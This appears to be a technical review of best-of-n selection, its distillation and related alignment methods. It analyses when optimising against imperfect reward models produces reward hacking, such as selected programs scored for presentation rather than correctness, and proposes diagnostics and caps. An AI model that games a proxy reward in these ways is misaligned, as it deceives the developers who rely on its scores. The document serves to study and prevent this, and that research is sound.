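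After choosing the best model for each method with ArmoRM, the researchers tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A GPT-4 model judges each answer against one by GPT-4. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be without the effect of length. For the Llama models, the win rates were:

| Method | Magpie-Air, raw | Magpie-Air, length-controlled | UltraFeedback, raw | UltraFeedback, length-controlled |
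|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| SimPO | 49.6% | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.0% |
| REBEL | 45.5% | 46.3% | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| QRPO | 56.5% | 50.6% | 65.6% | 49.8% |

QRPO has the highest win rate in every column, but its lead over SimPO on UltraFeedback shrinks from 26 points to less than 3 once the benchmark controls for length. Much of the raw lead seems to come from longer answers. That lead could not have been predicted from the training reward, because ArmoRM gave SimPO's model a slightly higher average reward than QRPO's. With Mistral, QRPO's length-controlled win rate is within half a point of the best competing method on both datasets.

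The paper's claim about length bias uses a different measurement. The researchers compared the length of each test answer with the lengths of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, then checked whether training had raised the probability of longer answers more than that of shorter ones. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, it had under DPO and SimPO, but QRPO did not show this trend. The trend was as strong under SimPO as under DPO even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average, so it could not have been detected from average length alone.

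The use of ranks doesn't separate the methods with this bias from those without it. Neither QRPO nor REBEL shows the bias, but QRPO uses ranks and REBEL trains on differences between raw rewards. DPO and SimPO do show it, although they learn only which answer is better.

Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the reward model, ArmoRM. Its developers had trained it to counteract length bias, and turning its scores into preferences may discard that correction. But on Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference answer per prompt, so its reward was also just a win or a loss, which weakens this explanation. The form of the loss could also explain the difference, because QRPO and REBEL both train towards a fixed target, while the losses of DPO and SimPO keep falling as the gap between two answers grows. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

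The paper also reports that with a very small $\beta$, models improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply, which resembles reward hacking. The researchers attribute this to training that mostly lowers the probability of the sampled answers without controlling where the lost probability goes. This failure of optimisation can occur even with a perfect reward. Identifying reward hacking would require seeing the training reward stay high or rise while another measure of quality fell.

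On programming problems, the reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 22.3% for SimPO and 20.9% for the starting model. Passing tests is much closer to the real goal than a reward model's score is, so this is good evidence that QRPO learns useful skills. But it also means the reward has few errors to exploit, so the experiment hardly tests robustness to them.

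### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes the spacing of the scores while keeping the ranking of the answers fixed, then compares distilled models with KL-regularised ones on a separate true reward. None of them injects outlying scores either. The comparison between variational best-of-n and PPO comes closest, but the film-review experiment had no separate judge, and the summarisation experiment used only one strength of optimisation and a fitted curve that reintroduces part of the reward's scale.

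The missing experiment could combine existing designs. A gold model would label comparisons, and a smaller proxy would learn from them. The researchers would then prepare four versions of the proxy's scores: the originals, one standardised for each prompt, one that compresses differences at the top, and one that stretches them. All four rank the answers to each prompt in the same order, so they have the same calibration curve.

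One group of models would train on each of the four versions with ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Another would use the same algorithm with $\log F$ as the reward, estimated by counting. With five strengths of optimisation and three random seeds, the first group needs 60 runs and the second only 15, because all four versions give it the same rewards. The total of 75 is a third of the number of models Matrenok and colleagues trained for each method. Repeating a few of the second group's runs on the stretched scores would check that the software doesn't accidentally use the raw scores.

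The gold model would score every checkpoint, including those after the peak, and the researchers would compare the two groups at equal KL divergence. They would also need to turn off any automatic standardisation in the training software, or at least report it, since it could remove some of the differences the experiment is meant to test.

A second part would add outliers. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a harmless marker, such as a particular closing phrase, and the proxy gives those answers a bonus large enough to rank them above all others. Exact best-of-16 would return marked answers 15% of the time however large the bonus is, while KL-regularised training with a fixed $\beta$ should return them more often as the bonus grows. If a distilled model used the marker much more than 15% of the time, it would have learned to overuse it, exceeding the limit that holds for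 its target, exact best-of-16.

The comparison with standardised scores would matter most, because a careful developer might well use them anyway. If training on $\log F$ gave a higher true reward than training on those scores, that would directly support Sessa and colleagues' conjecture. If it beat training on only the stretched scores, the experiment would support the weaker claim that distillation protects against a badly chosen scale.

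## What have tests of selection on fixed sets of answers found?

To see how true reward changes with n, researchers can sample many answers to each prompt, score them once, and calculate what best-of-n would return at every n, without training a model for each one. The result is the true reward that a perfectly distilled model would reach.

These experiments rarely find clear harm from established reward models at the values of n they cover. Most of the clear failures come from reward models that are little better than chance, or worse, at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Small reward models trained on noisy labels fail more easily.

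### One set of answers, every n

Suppose that we have K answers to a prompt and know which are correct. We sort them by proxy reward, with rank 1 the lowest, and draw n of them at random. The answer at rank $j$ wins if we draw it and the other $n-1$ answers all rank below it, which has probability

$$P(\text{rank } j \text{ wins}) = \binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

Adding up these probabilities over the correct answers gives the expected correctness of best-of-n. For example, take five answers that are, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong:

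| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is correct | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

These experiments use the scores only to sort answers, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the whole curve unchanged. The experiments therefore test whether errors in the reward still cause harm when a method uses only the ranking, but they can't test whether the reward's scale matters or whether best-of-n is safer than KL-regularised training.

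### Simulated errors

Gui, Shao and colleagues, whose theory links the true reward of best-of-n to the calibration curve, also ran the most extensive tests. They began with 162 simulations, one for each combination of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. Each simulation used 20,000 sets of 512 answers. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was too large to be chance, allowing for their having picked the peak after seeing the curve.

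In the main group of 54 simulations, the true reward was uniformly distributed. Downturns occurred in 24 of them, at every correlation for Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, which have the heaviest tails. Gaussian and Laplace errors produced none, as the theory predicts. Student-t errors with 10 and 30 degrees of freedom also produced none. In theory the true reward must eventually fall for these errors too, but n = 512 was too small to show it.

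A more accurate proxy delayed and reduced the loss of true reward but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the proxy's correlation with true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the loss at n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward.

The researchers ran 12 further simulations with Gaussian errors whose size depended on the answer's quality. Bad answers had the noisiest scores in six of these, and four of those six showed downturns. In the worst one, the true reward peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations. Even the best possible answer was 1.73 standard deviations above average, so a drop of that size made best-of-512 worse than choosing at random.

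### Mathematics problems with the question removed

To test selection on real answers, Gui, Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to generate 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. They scored every answer with four reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, as is normal, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported downturn.

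The researchers then showed the reward models only the answers. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, failed clearly on MATH. They tested it on the same answers with two more inputs, one that replaced the question with a placeholder and one that used the question from a different problem:

| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Correctness of the top 1%, compared with average | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
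| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (could be chance) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (could be chance) |

The missing question can't fully explain the damage, because the placeholder also hides the question and does almost none. The answer-only input also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas reward models normally see answers as the assistant's reply. The researchers consider this change of format an important confound. A developer could make the same change by accident, and the reward model would still return scores that look normal.

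The grading may also account for some of the loss. The grader looked for a boxed final answer, and Tulu's top-ranked answers in the failing condition were 2.6 percentage points less likely to contain one, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their formatting. The top-ranked answers were also shorter than the rest, so the loss did not come from the usual preference for long answers.

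*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates on GSM8K. This seems to conflict with the results of Gui, Shao and colleagues, who found no supported downturn on that benchmark with either input. All eight of their GSM8K curves do peak early, between n = 4 and n = 32, and then lose up to 0.7 points. But even a flat, noisy curve appears to decline after its highest point, so this is weak evidence of hacking. The disagreement could come from different reward models or from a stricter standard of proof.

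### Where public reward models fail

The broadest test used a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The prompts covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with about 500 for each task. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. The answers and reward models date from 2024 or earlier.

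To find reward models that go wrong at the top of the ranking, the researchers used a *tail statistic*, the average correctness of the top-ranked answers minus the average correctness of all answers. In terms of the calibration curve,

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \bar Q\big)\,du$$

where $\bar Q$ is the overall average and $\tau$ is the quantile at which the top group begins. With 32 answers per prompt, they used the top four. A negative value means that a random answer is more likely to be correct than one the reward model ranks in its top eighth.

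Six of the 65 combinations had a negative value, and all six were in programming:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail statistic | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
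| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus shows a clear rise and then a fall. For the last four models, any selection lowers correctness, because they rank wrong programs above right ones more often than the reverse. This happens even with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

Kwa and colleagues tested the Starling reward model for heavy tails and found that its scores looked roughly normal. They used ordinary text instead of code, but the contrast shows why a roughly normal score distribution offers little reassurance.

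The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to parse without errors, to have a documented main function and to come with an explanation outside the code. This suggests that the reward models were scoring presentation, though the researchers stress that these correlations don't establish a cause.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used the same design for simulated robots. They saved 75 candidate actions at each decision and added errors to the positions that a checking program predicted for nearby objects. A selection rule discarded every action the program flagged as unsafe and chose the best remaining one. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with the first 5 candidates and in 161 with all 75. Part of this rise may come from the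 counting, because decisions where the program flagged every candidate were left out, and there are fewer of those when n is large.

### Predicting failures and capping n

A developer can use a tail statistic to limit n. Gui, Shao and colleagues split each task's prompts into halves. If the statistic was negative in one half, they chose the n from 1 to 32 that worked best in that half and tested it on the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in all.

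In nine of the 130 tests, the n chosen on one half clearly beat n = 32 on the other half. The researchers compared how well three measures predicted these cases, using the AUC, which is the probability that a measure assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of this kind than to a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail statistic | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
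| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The tail statistic and ordinary ranking accuracy perform almost equally well, because all six reward models with negative tails in the table of failures rank at most slightly more than half of the pairs correctly. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail among the answers it scores highest, as one of the simulations showed, but this collection contains no clear example. A developer who measured ranking accuracy separately for each task would have caught these failures without the tail statistic.

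The spread of the highest scores did no better than guessing. It doesn't show whether the answers with those scores are right or wrong.

The tail statistic can also miss failures, depending on how many top answers it includes. In the earlier example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the top eighth still has an average true reward of 0.55, compared with 0.45 overall, so the statistic is positive even though best-of-32 has a true reward of only 0.18. The top sixteenth averages 0.19, so using that smaller group reveals the problem. In the public collection, using the top two answers instead of the top four flagged one more case, in graduate-level science, and predicted failures about equally well.

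Capping n raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations and 0.85 points across all 65, so nearly all of the overall gain came from those six. For four of them the best n was 1, which means not using the reward model for programming at all.

The researchers also tested soft best-of-n with quantiles in place of raw rewards. It picks one of the 32 answers at random, with probability proportional to

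$$\exp(\lambda u)$$

where $u$ is the answer's quantile among the 32. A larger $\lambda$ favours the top answers more strongly. The researchers chose $\lambda$ on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. This gained 9.2 points in the failing combinations, the same as the cap, and 0.68 points overall, a little less than the cap because it slightly lowered correctness elsewhere.

### Finding the best n

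Khalaf and colleagues studied a setting where the true reward is a score instead of a right-or-wrong label. They used a dataset of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, written by a small Pythia model and given "gold" scores by a larger reward model. They then trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They used 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with noise in 25% of the labels. Four random seeds per setting gave 32 proxies, which scored all the answers to 800 prompts.

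Reward hacking appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. With others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. The proxies were far smaller than the reward models developers use, so the results are better evidence of how failures develop than of how common they are. In later experiments, Khalaf and colleagues also reported hacking on the science and general-knowledge benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gui, Shao and colleagues found no negative tails on those two benchmarks, but they couldn't examine values of n above 32.

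HedgeTune, their method for finding the best n, first converts the proxy scores to quantiles, so it has the full invariance. It then solves this equation for n:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n\log u$ is positive for quantiles above $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below. Raising n therefore makes answers above that quantile more likely and answers below it less likely. At the best n, the resulting gains and losses in expected true reward cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. The best n is 12.5, and best-of-12 and best-of-13 do equally well.

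With a fixed set of answers, a developer can get the same result by calculating the whole curve and taking its highest point. This is also safer, because HedgeTune assumes that the curve turns at most once. If it turns more than once, the equation has several solutions, some of which are low points.

### Drawing n at random

Best-of-n can only be adjusted in whole steps, and the step from n = 1 to n = 2 is large. *Best-of-Poisson*, also from Khalaf and colleagues, makes the adjustment continuous by drawing n at random for each request. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$ and adds 1, so that there is always at least one candidate. The probability that the winner lies at or below quantile $u$ is then

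$$u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

The first factor accounts for the guaranteed candidate and the second for the random number of others. Distillation doesn't need a random number of candidates, because its target is defined even when n is not a whole number.

Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the exponential tilt with the quantile as the reward, which has the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. At the same win rate, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the tilt's. Khalaf and colleagues therefore present it as a training-free substitute for KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They assume that the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and argue that this loses little generality because any scores can be converted to quantiles. But the conversion changes the exponential tilt, so Best-of-Poisson is a substitute for reinforcement learning on quantiles,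 not on the original scores.

It doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, since $\mu$ still has to be chosen well. In the example with the worthless top 5%, its true reward peaks at 0.60, using about 4.5 candidates on average, while best-of-4 reaches 0.62.

Soft selection by rank suffers less than best-of-n when n is too large. In Khalaf and colleagues' test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from n = 50 onwards, even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5%. In the example with the worthless 5%, soft selection with $\lambda$ = 4.5 approaches a true reward of 0.59 as n grows, whereas best-of-64 falls to 0.04. Soft selection never beats best-of-4 in this example, so its advantage is that generating too many candidates does no harm. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time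 Alignment* (2026) pursues the same goal with a regularised form of best-of-n whose win rate does not fall as n grows.

Like HedgeTune, soft selection and the cap need true rewards for a sample of answers.

### From selection to a trained model

Before distilling best-of-n, a developer can use a fixed set of answers to measure how answer quality changes with n. If best-of-16 gives worse answers than best-of-4, a model that imitates best-of-16 perfectly will also be worse, so the developer can choose n before training. Good results on the fixed set are weaker evidence about the trained model, because training is imperfect.

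A model may fall short of its target, as RAFT did, which can help if the target lies beyond the peak. It may also overshoot. Best-of-n can only return answers that the reference model wrote, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that training can make a very rare behaviour common and reusable on other inputs. This could plausibly happen with the polished wrong programs. Documentation and tidy explanations are easier to learn than correctness, so a model trained on selected programs might add them everywhere without solving more problems.

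Best-of-n and distillation also differ in how they handle new prompts. Best-of-n scores fresh candidates for every prompt, while a distilled model answers without using the reward model. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested their caps on held-out prompts and showed that the right n for selection carries over to new prompts of the same kind. Only testing a trained model can show whether its learned behavior carries over equally well.

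Repeated training can also quickly exceed the range of n that has been tested. Five rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, reach n = 32, the limit of the public collection, and eight rounds reach the 256 answers of the mathematics experiment. Even a set of 12,600 answers covers only 13 rounds. J-BOND has no fixed n, so it can pass any of these limits without the developer noticing.

The model writing the answers also changes from round to round, which can change how well the reward model works. On programming problems, Eurus had a tail statistic of +13.0 points for answers by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail statistics of the other five failing reward models also changed sign depending on which model wrote the programs. A curve measured on the reference model's answers can therefore become outdated during training, so a developer who trains in rounds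 would have to keep sampling and checking new answers from the current model.

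## What is lost when the size of reward differences is discarded?

Using only the order of the scores loses useful information whenever the size of a difference matters. Several methods restore it, but they lose some of the invariance and need extra tuning.

### Small and large differences count the same

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and nearly every answer is a correct sentence about Paris. If the scores lie within 0.1 of each other, the exponential tilt with $\beta$ = 1 makes no answer more than 11% more likely. Best-of-16 can make the top answer 16 times as likely, because it uses only the answers' ranks, which spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 even when the scores are nearly equal. Which answer wins then depends on small errors in the reward model. This hardly matters to the person asking, but a distilled model may learn whatever the winners have in common, such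 as a needless extra sentence, and repeat it elsewhere.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block construct an extreme case in which some answers are excellent and the rest are almost equal to one another in quality. The reward model randomly adds or subtracts a small error, twice as large as the differences among the ordinary answers. If 10% of the answers are excellent, the reward model misranks about 20% of all pairs. Shrinking the errors and those differences together makes the scores almost perfectly accurate but doesn't reduce the share of misranked pairs.

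Ranking also gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose that the scores for prompt A have a standard deviation of 0.1 and those for prompt B have one of 2, both normally distributed. The table compares best-of-16 with an exponential tilt that has the same average KL divergence over the two prompts:

| Method | Gain in score on A | Gain in score on B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.18 | 3.53 | 1.85 |
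| Exponential tilt, β = 0.74 | 0.01 | 5.41 | 2.71 |

The tilt gains 46% more on average because it leaves prompt A almost unchanged and uses nearly all of its KL divergence where answers differ most.

The loss of information may be most serious for safety. Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, a dull one 10% of the time and a good one otherwise. The dull answer scores 0 and the good one 1:

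| Score of the harmful answer | How often best-of-2 returns it | How often the exponential tilt returns it, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 1.6% |
| −10 | 1% | 0.0002% |

Best-of-2 treats the harmful answer as one rank below the dull one in both rows. A larger n would make the harmful answer rarer, but it would also select more strongly for the top-ranked answers, where the reward model may be unreliable.

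A model could win most comparisons and still be dangerous, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of an answer that starts with a refusal and then provides malicious instructions anyway. It may beat an answer that provides them directly, though both are harmful.

### The lost information may not be reliable

These examples assume that the sizes of the score differences are meaningful, but Gui and colleagues argued that comparisons may not identify them. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a difference in scores measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much the choice matters. People might agree 98% of the time about which of two limericks is better, but only 60% of the time about which of two pieces of medical advice is safer. The limericks would then have the larger score difference,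 so the exponential tilt would favor the better limerick more strongly than the safer advice.

Developers could instead ask people how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) calls this *cardinal* feedback, while *ordinal* feedback records only which answer is better. In its experiments, models trained with cardinal feedback got better ratings and higher scores on preference benchmarks. The paper suggests refining the method by asking what people would pay for a better answer out of a fixed budget, or by inferring ratings from their choices between lotteries.

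Monteiro Paes and colleagues also recommend collecting data on how strong preferences are. They note that many newer reward models grade answers against a written rubric, so the size of a score can be interpreted directly. The case for using only ranks is weaker for these models than for models trained only on comparisons.

### Pass/fail rewards

When a reward only records whether an answer passes a test, all passing answers tie. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that pass. Best-of-n returns a failing answer only if all n candidates fail, so

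$$P(\text{pass}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the software breaks ties at random, the passing answers keep their relative probabilities. Each becomes more likely by the same factor, $[1-(1-p)^n]/p$. For n = 16, the results are:

| Pass rate of the reference model | Pass rate of best-of-16 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.69 |
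| 90% | almost 100% | 0.11 |

Without ties, the KL divergence would be 1.84 in every row. With ties, best-of-n makes little change to the model's answers on prompts it already handles well, which avoids the problem with the answers about Paris. Best-of-n also loses nothing compared with the exponential tilt on any single prompt. Both methods multiply the probability of every passing answer by one factor and that of every failing answer by another, so they are identical for some value of $\beta$. But the matching $\beta$ depends on the prompt's pass rate, and is 0.27 at 10% and 0.09 at 50%.

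A pass/fail reward also limits the reward hacking that best-of-n selection can cause. Suppose 80% of the programs that pass the tests are correct, as are 5% of those that fail. With a pass rate of 10%, best-of-16 raises the share of correct programs from 12.5% to 66%. A larger n brings the share closer to 80% and never lowers it, because the reward doesn't rank passing programs against each other, so selection can't favor those with unreliably high scores.

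Discarding the size of reward differences makes a near miss count the same as a completely wrong answer. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Before training, the model solved 21.1% of the CodeContests test problems on a single attempt. Rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed raised this to 25.7%, whereas a pass-or-fail reward lowered it to 9.2%.

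Part of the explanation may be that pass/fail rewards often give no signal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail in 66% of cases, and GRPO can't learn from attempts that all get the same reward. But a missing signal alone would leave the model unchanged, so something else must have gone wrong in training. The share of tests passed also ranks the failing programs, and best-of-n can use that ranking, so the result doesn't show that the size of reward differences matters.

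### Is best-of-n optimal?

Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, seem to disagree about how good best-of-n is. Both assume that a method can only sample answers from the reference model and look up their scores, but they assume the developer wants to maximise different things.

Huang and colleagues want a high average true reward. They assume that the proxy has a small root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, and compare each method with some better model $\pi^*$. The comparison depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the reference model represents the better model's answers:

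$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A small C means that sampling from the reference model soon produces answers like those of $\pi^*$. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a loss much below $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ relative to $\pi^*$. For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is roughly

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

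leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows, while the second, which comes from the n-fold bound, rises. With C = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the best n is about 160 and the loss about 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the best possible method. Better reward models don't close this gap. With the best n, the loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so a reward model with a thousandth of the error reduces it only by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues construct cases that show this rate can't be improved.

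Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y)-t}{\beta}\right)$$

and samples answers in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$. The method chooses the cutoff $t$ so that the average weight over n candidates is 1. This approximates the optimum of reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL penalty does. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the loss matches the best possible rate.

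The weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. Recall the glitch that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, with all other answers scoring equally. The table shows how often each method would return it, using exact weights and $\beta$ = 1:

| Lead of the glitch | Best-of-16 | InferenceTimePessimism | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0016% | 0.0002% | 0.0003% |
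| 10 points | 0.0016% | 0.0011% | 2.2% |
| 20 points | 0.0016% | 0.0021% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 points | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 100% |

InferenceTimePessimism is much less sensitive to the scale of the reward than the exponential tilt is, but the scale still matters. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes nothing, because the cutoff shifts by the same amount. Multiplying all scores by the same number changes the result unless $\beta$ is rescaled to match. A nonlinear change, or a multiplier that differs between prompts, can also change the result.

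In experiments with the model Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on three sets of questions. With 8,192 candidates, InferenceTimePessimism was more accurate than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations, but only one difference was well outside the margins of error. With the smallest reward model on school mathematics, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the reference model, whereas InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

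Sriraman and Block aim for a high win rate instead. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$, the share of pairs it misranks, counting a mismatch over a tie as half an error. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best guarantee any method can, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof relies on two properties of best-of-n. First, because of the n-fold bound, misranked pairs can distort its win rate by at most $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$. Second, no other way of choosing from a given set of candidates can do better according to the proxy.

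In the earlier paper, best-of-n fails when rare answers have very high true rewards. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 has a reward of 1,000 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. Replacing an answer at the 99th percentile with that rare answer greatly increases the average reward but raises the win rate by only about one percentage point.

The two theorems are therefore compatible, and each paper's preferred method can do badly at the other's goal. Sriraman and Block show that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than a rank-based method at achieving a high win rate. They also show that a reward model can misrank few pairs and still cause a large loss of average reward. Suppose the model gives the same top score to 1% of answers, but a tenth of those are worthless, as are all the answers outside the 1%. The model misranks only about 0.1% of pairs, yet in the worst case any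 method loses at least 10% of the achievable reward, or 100 points if each good answer is worth 1,000.

For pass/fail rewards, the two goals coincide, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason their experiments, which all used right-or-wrong answers, showed so little difference.

A developer who wants people to prefer the model's answers as often as possible has little reason to give up ranks. But a developer who cares how bad the worst answers are needs a goal that depends on the size of reward differences, and a reward model that measures those differences reliably. Even then, using ranks may lose little in practice, since best-of-n came close to the highest possible average proxy reward in tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, although the largest gains required almost 10,000 candidates per prompt.

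Keeping performance stable as n grows doesn't require reward sizes either. Sriraman and Block propose sampling n answers and picking one at random from, say, the top quarter. No answer then becomes more than about four times as likely as it was before, however large n is. In the earlier example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the true reward with this method approaches 0.68 as n grows, whereas best-of-64 falls to 0.04. The method uses only ranks, so it keeps the full invariance, but the developer still has to choose what share of the answers to pick from.

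### Soft best-of-n and its temperature

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is called the *temperature*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how many candidates the method needs to approximate the exponential tilt with $\beta = \lambda$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

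where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1, three candidates are enough at $\lambda$ = 1, but $\lambda$ = 0.1 takes about 55,000. Multiplying all the rewards by ten without changing $\lambda$ has the same effect as that change in temperature. The method therefore ignores a constant added to all the scores for a prompt, but a uniform stretch requires retuning $\lambda$, and a nonlinear change alters the result.

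The paper illustrates the benefit with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n falls short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n can come close to that trade-off with fewer candidates if the temperature isn't too low. The example confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the method on errors in a real reward model.

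### Best-of-Tails

Choosing one temperature for all prompts may be too crude. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the shape of the weights to each prompt. They rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and give each candidate the weight

$$w(y) = \left[1+(\alpha-1)\,\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The weight is exponential, as in soft best-of-n, when $\alpha$ is close to 1, and linear when $\alpha$ is 2. The method chooses $\alpha$ by applying the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how a distribution behaves at its extremes, to the highest scores among the n candidates. This measures how closely those scores cluster near the maximum of 1.

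Hsu and colleagues call a distribution with many answers near the maximum "heavy-tailed", which is different from the rare, enormous scores that Kwa and colleagues studied. The method moves towards the cautious straight line when many answers score near the maximum, and towards the exponential when high scores are rare. With the paper's example setting of 0.1 for the midpoint between the two regimes, $\alpha$ is 1.93 if the top five of 16 candidates score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. It is 1.34 if they score 0.35, 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.30.

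Even adding a constant to every reward affects Best-of-Tails, because both the weights and the estimator depend on where 0 and 1 lie on the reward scale. With $\alpha$ = 2 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 give weights of 3 and 7. Adding 0.3 to both rewards gives weights of 6 and 10, which favour the better answer less. Stretching all rewards by the same factor has no effect if the developer divides by the new maximum, but a nonlinear change still does. The developer also has to choose $\lambda$, the midpoint and the number of top scores to use.

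The researchers tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 candidates. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline as best-of-n and soft best-of-n did. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for which a separate reward model supplied the true reward.

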